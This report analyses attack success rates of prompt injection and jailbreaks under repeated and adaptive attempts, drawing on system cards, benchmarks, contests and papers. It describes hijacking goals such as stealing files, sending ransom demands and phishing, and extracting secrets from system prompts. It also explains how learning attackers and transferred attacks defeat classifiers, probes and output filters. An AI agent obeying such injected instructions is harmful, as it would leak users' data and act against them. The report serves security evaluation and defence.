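Large retry experiments are hard for researchers to run on commercial services. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only open models, partly because submitting harmful queries to commercial ones often led to account suspensions. Monteuuis and colleagues avoided commercial models because the tests would probably break the providers' terms. The services that are best at stopping repeated attacks may therefore have the fewest published measurements.

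Tests on commercial models may also remove some of the models' protection. Hughes and colleagues switched off an optional safety filter on Gemini, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. That is realistic for an attacker who buys direct access to the model, but not for one who uses another company's chatbot, because that company controls the filter.

Audits with few attempts can miss requests that succeed only after many. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found diminishing returns from drawing more answers to the same prompt and concluded that a moderate number is often enough to reveal most harmful behaviour that testers can observe in practice. But the average across requests also levels off when the remaining requests are harder, and a patient attacker may want one of those.

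The best-of-N success curves also leave out the chance of being caught. If each attempt had a 10% chance of getting the account closed, an attacker would lose about 1,000 accounts over 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues didn't measure how long an ordinary account would have lasted.

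## What developers and evaluators measure when agents face many attempts

In January 2025, CAISI published a small test of how retries affect attacks on an agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that researchers at ETH Zurich had built for testing hijacking. The attacks had five goals. The mildest was to make the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to make it email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The other three were to run a malicious script, leak a login code, and send a phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day. The attacks' average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt each to 80% with 25 attempts each.

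If every attempt had had the same 57% chance of success, six attempts would have given a 99% chance of at least one success, and all 25 would have failed less than once in a billion times. The average reached only 80% because some attacks hardly ever worked. An attack with an 11% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, so most of the remaining failures must have come from attacks with a much lower chance per attempt.

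An average over the five goals also gives the harmless email as much weight as the ransom demand. CAISI points out that the file theft succeeded much less often than average but would do far more damage than the email, and that running the malicious script was both easy to cause and dangerous. Retries add little to attacks that nearly always work on the first try, so the rise from 57% to 80% came from the harder goals.

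In CAISI's other result, newly written attacks raised the single-attempt success rate from 11% to 81%. If the old attack had an 11% chance of success on every task, an attacker would need about 15 independent attempts with it to reach 81%.

### From one attempt to two hundred

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for repeated attempts in its system cards, the reports on safety tests and capabilities that it releases with new models. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan collected attacks from an arena where thousands of experts attacked leading models, kept those that worked on several models, and measured how often an attacker would succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Opus 4.5 as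 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%, and puts the rates for rival models as high as 92%.

At 4.7% per attempt, the simple formula gives a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The estimate is decent for ten attempts but poor for a hundred, because by then mostly hard cases remain. An attacker with a hundred attempts had a 63% chance of success against Opus 4.5. The chance would be the same against a defence that stops exactly 99% of attempts in every case, even though Opus 4.5 let through nearly five times as many first attempts.

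The next card, for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, gave results for 1 and 200 attempts by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and trial and error. Anthropic reported that no attack on the model succeeded in coding tasks, even with 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts reached 78.6% of the attacker's goals at least once. Extra safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. (All four are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting.)

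At either single-attempt rate, the formula predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts. Later cards report 14 computer-use test cases, and 78.6% and 57.1% would correspond to 11 and 8 of them. The safeguards nearly halved the per-attempt rate but protected only three more cases against an attacker with 200 attempts.

Gray Swan had strengthened the computer-use attacker for this card. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had resisted every attack by the earlier version, so the test could no longer show progress. The earlier version also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6, while the new one succeeded on 17.8% of attempts. The stronger attacker may therefore explain some of the gap between 0% in coding and 78.6% in computer use, and a weak attacker may partly explain the 0% in coding. VentureBeat's account is misleading because it attributed the gap to moving the same attack to a different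 kind of system.

### A new benchmark, with fewer attempts

By mid-2026, Claude models had been at or near the best possible score on Agent Red Teaming for several releases, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. The benchmark uses attacks from public contests such as the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. In each scenario, the attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send money.

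The table shows ASR@k on this benchmark. The July figures come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5 and the September figures from its card for Fable 5.1. The last column applies the simple formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | Attack set | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 | Formula at k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% (see below) |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
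| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | 38% |

For Fable 5.1, the rounded rate of 0.1% would give 1.5% at 15 attempts. But Anthropic also reports the underlying counts, which total five successes in 7,124 test runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, the formula gives 0.7% for ten attempts and 1.0% for 15, the same as the published figures. Five successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be a third of the 0.07% estimate or more than twice that estimate.

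The formula fits better here than it did for Opus 4.5, mainly because the success rates are low and there are few attempts. When an attacker expects far less than one success in 15 attempts, repeated successes in the same scenario are rare, so the cumulative success rate grows almost in proportion to k whether or not the scenarios differ in difficulty. Those differences would start to affect the fit at larger k. Opus 4.5's 63% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% are not directly comparable because the old benchmark went up to 100 attempts, the new one stops at 15, and the two use different attacks. For an attacker who doesn't learn between attempts, Fable 5.1's per-attempt rate of 0.07% implies at most a 13% chance of success within 200 attempts.

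The overall rate also combines settings with very different risks. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it was coding, and 0.0% when it used other software tools.

The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The July set had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September set had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also changed the test by leaving on its biology and cybersecurity classifiers, which pass the requests they flag to an older model. The older models did no worse than Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, so the new scenarios and attacks are the likelier cause of the rise. A company that treated the July figure as a fixed property of the model would have underestimated the September rate by more than half.

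Both figures depend on attacks that people developed against other models. Models targeted in the contests usually do worse on the benchmark because contestants tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves those models out to keep the comparison fair. The published rates therefore measure how well a new model resists these existing attacks, not how well it would resist someone who spent the same effort attacking it directly.

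Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in late September 2026 and reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its card. In November, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Attempts and scenarios

The Fable 5.1 card is most useful for studying retries where it gives both per-attempt and per-scenario rates for the same test. In the coding test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which inspect the material an agent retrieves and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The last column shows how many scenarios would have had at least one successful attack if every attempt had had the same chance of success. All the models used extended thinking.

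| Model | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 7 |

With probes on, Opus 5 resisted 99.6% of attempts, yet Shade broke 27.5% of the scenarios. The formula gives each scenario a 54% chance of being broken within 200 attempts. For Fable 5.1 it gives 98%, and the actual share was 45%. The per-attempt rate alone would make the agents seem very safe, but applying the formula to it overestimates the share of scenarios broken by about a factor of two.

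Together, the two rates show that the successes were spread unevenly across scenarios. Opus 5's 0.39% is about 31 successes, all in 11 scenarios, so p averaged about 1.4% in those scenarios. Fable 5.1's 2.05% is about 164 successes in 18 scenarios, where p averaged 4.6%. The other scenarios may not be safe either, because 200 failures in one scenario show only that p is probably below 1.5%, assuming the attempts were independent.

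Computer use gives a starker example. In July, 0.54% of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 succeeded (15 out of 2,800), all in the same scenario. Attempts in that scenario succeeded 7.5% of the time, while attempts in the other 13 never succeeded. By contrast, the two successes against Fable 5.1 in September came in two different scenarios. At its per-attempt rate of 0.07%, the formula gives 1.9 broken scenarios out of 14, almost exactly the number observed.

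Probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded much more than the share of scenarios broken. For Opus 5 in the coding test, they cut successful attempts by a factor of nearly seven but broken scenarios only from 27 to 11. The gap was wider against a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Probes lowered its per-attempt success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but it still broke all 40 scenarios. If every scenario had had the average rate, probes would have raised the average number of attempts needed per success from about 1.1 to 5.5, which matters to an attacker who gets one attempt but hardly at all to one who gets 200.

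Against this stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 with probes had the lowest per-attempt attack success rate of the models Anthropic tested, at 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. For Sonnet 5, the per-attempt rate was 15.76% and the attacker succeeded in 35 scenarios. The two measures therefore rank these two models in opposite orders, though a difference of one scenario could easily be chance.

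### Which model the coding test measured

The results in the Fable 5.1 rows come mostly from Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flagged so many of the coding tasks that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first test without probes. Attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker, and no attack on any of them succeeded.

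By the rule of three, no successes in 2,826 independent attempts would put the per-attempt success rate below about 0.11%. But Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the classifier didn't route to Opus 4.8, and the rerouted requests may have had the most dangerous content. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rerouted attacks.

The same switch probably explains why Opus 5 did much worse in September than in July. With probes on, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against it rose from 0.18% to 0.39%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 4 to 11. In the September test without probes, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests, while the July tests didn't include this fallback. The attacker seems to have been about as strong both times, because results barely changed for Sonnet 5, which had no fallback in either month. Without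 probes, 0.31% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded in July and 0.3% in September, with 7 scenarios broken each time.

A safeguard against one danger can therefore make another worse. The classifier is meant to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks, but in this test it switched the work to a model that outsiders could hijack more easily. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Users of Fable 5.1 would get the same fallback, so the combined figure is the right one for judging the product, though it is a poor measure of the model itself.

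### The 1% in the browser report

In November 2025, Anthropic gave more users access to its Chrome extension, which lets Claude read web pages and act on them. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which Anthropic published at the time, reports an attack success rate of 1% and says this "still represents meaningful risk". Anthropic's automated attacker combined techniques already known to be effective and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

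The 1% rate counts only attacks that the model encountered. This makes the comparison between models fairer, because a model that never opens the page with the hidden instruction hasn't resisted anything. If agents often missed planted attacks, the success rate among all planted attacks would be lower than 1%. An attacker who hides instructions on a rarely visited page would fail mostly because agents don't open it.

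The 1% most naturally means that one in a hundred of the attacks the model encountered succeeded. If so, we can infer almost nothing from it about the risk to any one environment. If the model encountered all 100 attacks in every environment, one attack could have succeeded in each, so that a persistent attacker always got through. Or every attack could have succeeded in one environment in a hundred and none in the rest. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 63% of the environments.

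Anthropic also used a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge in this test. Anthropic expected the judge to produce some false positives but miss very few successes, so the 1% figure may be slightly too high.

Later cards are clearer. The Opus 4.6 card reports attempts and scenarios separately for a new browser test, which has ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios and uses a program to judge the results. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 6.40% of attempts and at least once in 18.77% of scenarios, while the formula predicts 48% of scenarios. With its launch safeguards and without extended thinking, the rates were 0.21% of attempts and 1.03% of scenarios. The formula predicts 2.1% of scenarios in that case, so it is again more accurate at a low attempt rate.

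By September 2026, Anthropic was choosing environments in which the model always met the attack, so attempts in which it never did no longer lowered the measured success rate. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%) and in 10 of 110 environments. None succeeded with auto mode, which adds probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts would put p, the per-attempt success rate, below about 0.3% for the average environment. But each environment had only ten attempts, and a p as high as 26% would still produce ten failures in a row 5% of the time. Anthropic had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 rather than Fable 5.1.

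### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's recent headline figures are per-attempt rates. In August 2026 it updated its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) with results from GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three versions. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that should take priority, such as those from the company running the service. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest. TechRepublic cautions that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a breach in real use.

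Gray Swan's benchmark suggests how much retries might raise such rates. In July, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's own figure, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, which reverses the three versions' ranking in OpenAI's test. The number of attempts may be part of the reason, but the attacks and scenarios also differ.

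*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If these are also shares of attempts, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. The average success rate for an attacker who makes 100 attempts and doesn't learn from them could then be anywhere from 2.87% to 95%. A second figure, for scenarios or for repeated attempts, would narrow this range a great deal.

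OpenAI reports that its attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public contest, compared with 13% for human testers. The target was the older GPT-5.1. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of attempts, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI cut the risk by a factor of twenty.

The repeated-attempt figures here for Google's models come from Gray Swan's benchmark, as reported in Anthropic's cards. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate of any non-Anthropic model, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the other non-Anthropic models were between 24% and 53%. In July, Anthropic marked the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable because contestants had attacked that model directly.

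Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own models come out best, but Gray Swan ran the benchmark, and the setup put Claude at a disadvantage. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their added protection against prompt injection, but tested the others through their public services, which may have included such protection. Writing about the earlier Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat observed that other developers did not break their results down by type of agent. That breakdown matters a lot for Opus 4.8 because, before Anthropic added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browser attempts.

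### How closely the tests resemble real attacks

Anthropic calls its tests with Shade "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the Opus 4.6 card, it added that its computer-use scenarios were simpler than real work and that the agent could always find the planted instruction. On this view, the Opus 5 result of 11 out of 40 scenarios overstates the danger.

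The card for Opus 4.5 contains the opposite warning, that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better than the benchmark's figures. Both statements can be right because they are about different tests. Results from a fixed set of borrowed attacks probably understate what a dedicated attacker could do, while an attacker trained on the test scenarios probably succeeds more often than a stranger could.

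Not knowing the target makes attacks harder, but how much harder varies. The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark came from people who were attacking other models, yet within 15 attempts they succeeded against most non-Claude models 24% to 53% of the time, although those attackers did know the scenarios. CAISI's attacks also worked in other settings, which led its staff to conclude that real attackers might succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment.

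Detection could make a bigger difference if the operator acts on it. The probes cut successful attempts on Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39%, stopping about 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Suppose they also flag 85% of all other attempts, and the operator blocks a sender at the first flag. Each sender's chance of ever succeeding is then p/(p + d), which is about 0.5% with p = 0.39% and d = 85%. By comparison, attackers who could continue for 200 attempts succeeded in 27.5% of scenarios. With blocking, an attacker would need about 150 separate senders for a 50% chance of success.

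That calculation assumes the operator blocks senders instead of only removing the suspicious text. Blocking is harder when the instructions are on public web pages or in shared documents, where anyone can post under a new name.

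## Attackers who learn from failure: automated search and public contests

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k treats an attacker's hundredth attempt as no better than the first. That is wrong for anyone who reads each refusal and rewrites the attack to get around it. If p₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed, and so on, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

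1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k).

When the individual chances are small, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 1 − e^(−S), where S is their sum. A few good late attempts can add more to S than hundreds of poor early ones.

Suppose an attacker's p starts at 0.1% and doubles every 20 attempts. The table compares this attacker with one who never improves.

| Attempts so far | p in the latest 20 attempts | Chance of success so far | Chance if p stays at 0.1% |
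|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 60 | 0.4% | 13% | 5.8% |
| 80 | 0.8% | 26% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 46% | 9.5% |
| 120 | 3.2% | 72% | 11% |
| 140 | 6.4% | 93% | 13% |

The attacker who learns has a 95% chance of success after 143 attempts, while the attacker who doesn't learn needs 2,995 attempts to reach the same chance. A tester who watches only the first 20 attempts can't tell them apart, because each has a 98% chance of failing all 20. Real attackers don't improve this smoothly, and some get stuck.

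### Twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers that learn. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks use a model's internal calculations to find wording changes that make the desired answer more likely, so they need a copy of the model. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that come closer to success. In evolutionary search, a model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth kind came from a contest in which people wrote the attacks.

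An attacker can learn from failed attempts only if the feedback distinguishes between them. A search that used only whether each attempt succeeded would do little better than random guessing. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a second model therefore scores each attempt from 1 to 10, and the rewriting model receives the scores along with the target's responses.

Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised most of the rates above 90%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the reported rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded on 100% of harmful requests against circuit breaking and on 98% against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt.

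The table shows AgentDojo results for seven other defences, all protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack uses the benchmark's standard text. The medians leave out scenarios where the search never found a successful attack.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
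| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier screens for injections | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | Classifier screens for injections | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | Google's own screening service | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | Classifier screens for injections | 0% | 71% | 46 |

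The contrast was sharper on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

In these comparisons, the search had two advantages over the fixed attack, feedback and up to 800 attempts per scenario, so retries alone could account for part of the rise. When Nasr and colleagues combined MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time and the search 99%. The simple formula also gives near certainty for 800 attempts at 1% each, even without learning.

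Clearer evidence of learning comes from the attack on Data Sentinel, a defence that checks whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. The attacking model's first attempts all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. Against MELON on an open Llama model, describing the defence to the attacker raised the search's success rate from 76% with no information to 95%.

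These attacks used few attempts by the standards of automated attacks. The search used 800, and the reinforcement-learning attack used 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. By comparison, the standard version of the gradient method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce one short string. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so some scenarios remained hard even for an attacker that learned. Nasr and colleagues expect that several separate searches per scenario would break more scenarios than one longer search.

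These experiments tested whether each defence could fail, not the resources a real attack would need, and they gave the attacker advantages. For the classifiers, the search used the detector's confidence score on every attempt, which an outsider usually wouldn't see. Nobody closed the attacker's account. The results are strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is a poor guide to new ones, but they don't measure the chance of a breach in a service that monitors for repeated attempts.

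### People and programs

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text. For every challenge, at least one person succeeded. In the 29 scenarios that both contestants and the automated search attacked, contestants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

The comparison favours the people, because the search ran once per scenario while up to several hundred entrants tried each scenario independently. Counting a scenario as broken if any entrant succeeds is best-of-N with people in place of random variations. Only three entrants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

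The contest also shows that a per-attempt rate can mislead when attackers choose what to send. In one challenge, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the PromptGuard filter, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. The organisers rewarded the shortest successful text, so entrants had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked, which raises the rate without revealing a new weakness.

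### Nine ways to protect a secret

A later paper, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), followed a learning attacker for much longer. The researchers put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. An automated attacker tried to extract the secrets. In each round, it sent ten attacks, kept the five that had leaked most, and rewrote them for the next round, while also trying new strategies. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and they recommend such testing in the paper.

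The nine configurations were an undefended chatbot, six single defences, all the defences together, and all of them except a filter on the chatbot's answers. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, only the undefended chatbot had given everything away. When the attacker continued, five of the single defences collapsed:

| Defence | Round of collapse | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 | 390 |
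| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 | 2,770 |

In each case, the attacker had little or no success for a long time and then extracted the secrets in a single round. Unlike in the worked example, p seems to have jumped once the attacker found an approach that worked.

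The last defence in the table gives a rough measure of how much attackers learn. It leaked once in the first 250 attacks, a rate of 0.4%, and about 105 times over all 2,770 attacks, a rate of 3.8%. At the original rate there would have been about 11 leaks. The leaks were usually fragments of the defence's instructions. A tester who stopped after 25 rounds would have been misled by both the low rate and the harmlessness of the one fragment leaked.

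Only the two configurations with an output filter held throughout. The filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt, so an attacker can't persuade it to make an exception. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the judge worked almost the same way as the filter. It counted a leak only if the answer contained, verbatim, a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter would have blocked nearly all such answers before they reached the judge. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret one letter at a time or in code, the answer could have passed the filter and counted as a failed attack. The paper acknowledges this gap. The test shows that the filter stops verbatim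 leaks however long the attacker tries, but it doesn't show that the secrets are safe from other kinds of leaks.

The combination without the output filter did better than the paper's summary suggests. It allowed partial leaks in 23 of 5,000 attacks but never revealed a complete secret, whereas each of its layers had failed within 2,770 attacks when used alone. The combined result comes from a single run, however.

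### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Attackers in these experiments concentrated on one target at a time. In the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people could move freely between 13 models and dozens of scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. The entrants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

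The attackers broke every model. Their per-attempt success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. They succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, but against Opus 4.5 in only 13. If the roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 had been spread evenly over the scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the simple formula would predict about 30 broken scenarios instead of 13. Differences between scenarios therefore mattered a great deal, even though the attackers were people who learned.

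Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. This is compatible with p rising for a given target, because entrants could move on to a new scenario after breaking an easy one, and an improving attacker facing harder targets can have a steady success rate. But for two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes rose sharply when entrants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios.

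The rates probably overstate the risk from a stranger with one attempt. Entrants saw the whole conversation they were inserting text into and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to switch off extra filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

### Practising on one system to attack another

After the contest, the researchers tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken a robust model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken weak models rarely worked on robust ones. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern.

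Because attacks can transfer between models, an attacker can learn on a practice system, where every response is visible and nobody counts attempts, and then attack the victim once. For Sonnet 4.5, the average contest attempt had a 1% chance of success, but an attack that had already beaten Opus 4.5 had at least a 44% chance. An attacker would need 58 independent attempts at 1% each to reach a 44% chance. A limit on attempts doesn't affect an attacker who needs only one, and a detector has only one chance to flag the attack.

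The one-way pattern limits what an attacker can gain from practising on a weak downloaded model. Attacks developed against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time, though this is still two to ten times Opus 4.5's average rate in the contest. Attacks developed against Sonnet 4.5, a more closely related model, worked more than 10% of the time. Attackers usually do best by practising on the same model the victim uses, which anyone can pay to access if it is commercial. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

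These transfer rates may be somewhat too high, because entrants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest and the scenario stayed the same across models.

### Six thousand emails and no leak

Attackers did much worse in a public challenge that began in February 2026. Developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and access to a file of secrets, and offered $100 to the first person who could get it to reveal them. The assistant used OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 15 lines of security instructions. It received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). The total later reached about 6,000 emails, none of which worked (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*).

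By the rule of three, 6,000 failures put the 95% upper bound on the per-attempt success rate p at 3/6,000, or 0.05%. Even at that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of success. At Opus 4.5's contest rate of 0.5%, the emails would have produced about 30 leaks. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against injection is working, but still advises against relying on it where an attack could do irreversible damage.

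The bound assumes 6,000 independent attempts with the same success probability p, but the attempts in the challenge didn't meet that assumption. One person sent 20 variations of one idea in four minutes, and if that idea had no chance of working, the last 19 gave almost no new information. If each of the about 2,000 participants had only one distinct idea, the bound would be 0.15%. If they had 300 distinct ideas among them, it would be 1%.

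The attackers also had little chance to learn. Irarrázaval explained in the Hacker News thread *HackMyClaw* (hentrep, 2026) that he had told the assistant not to reply without his approval, partly because replies cost too much. Most people therefore sent an email and got no reply. He considers this realistic for such assistants, but thinks a patient attacker who could exchange 20 messages with the assistant would be more dangerous.

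Meanwhile, the assistant adapted to the attackers. It read emails in batches, so a subtle attack might arrive among twenty crude requests for the same file. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It began skipping messages it considered obvious attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. The value of p was probably lower for the later emails than for the first suspicious email in an ordinary inbox.

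Even a perfect bound would describe only the average participant. If one attacker in 10,000 could write an email that always worked, there would be an 82% chance that a group of 2,000 participants included none of them. A $100 prize is also unlikely to attract the most skilled attackers. A commenter in the thread claimed to have hijacked OpenClaw running the same model through a different email set-up, but gave no success rate.

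The email challenge shows that casual attacks on this assistant almost never worked, which is useful because casual attacks are common. Its result doesn't conflict with the contest's, because attackers in the contest had far more information and could choose among many scenarios. Opus 4.5 survived 24 of the contest's 37 scenarios, and the email challenge tested only one.

### Attempts that differ

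Automated attackers can repeat themselves as much as people do. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied PISmith and RL-Hammer, two reinforcement-learning programs that developers can use for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers ran both against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks with 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% with 4,282.

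They then trained separate copies of the model to resist each collection and tested them with three attacks that neither copy had seen. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most effective of the new attacks succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against it, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. Training on the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or another training method.

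This is probably because both programs kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Each program is rewarded for succeeding, which does little to encourage new tricks once one works. Both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

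To check this, He and colleagues used a language model to describe the technique behind each successful attack, grouped the descriptions, and measured how well the groups explained a separate set of attacks. For both programs, this score stopped rising early in training, even as the number of successful attacks kept growing.

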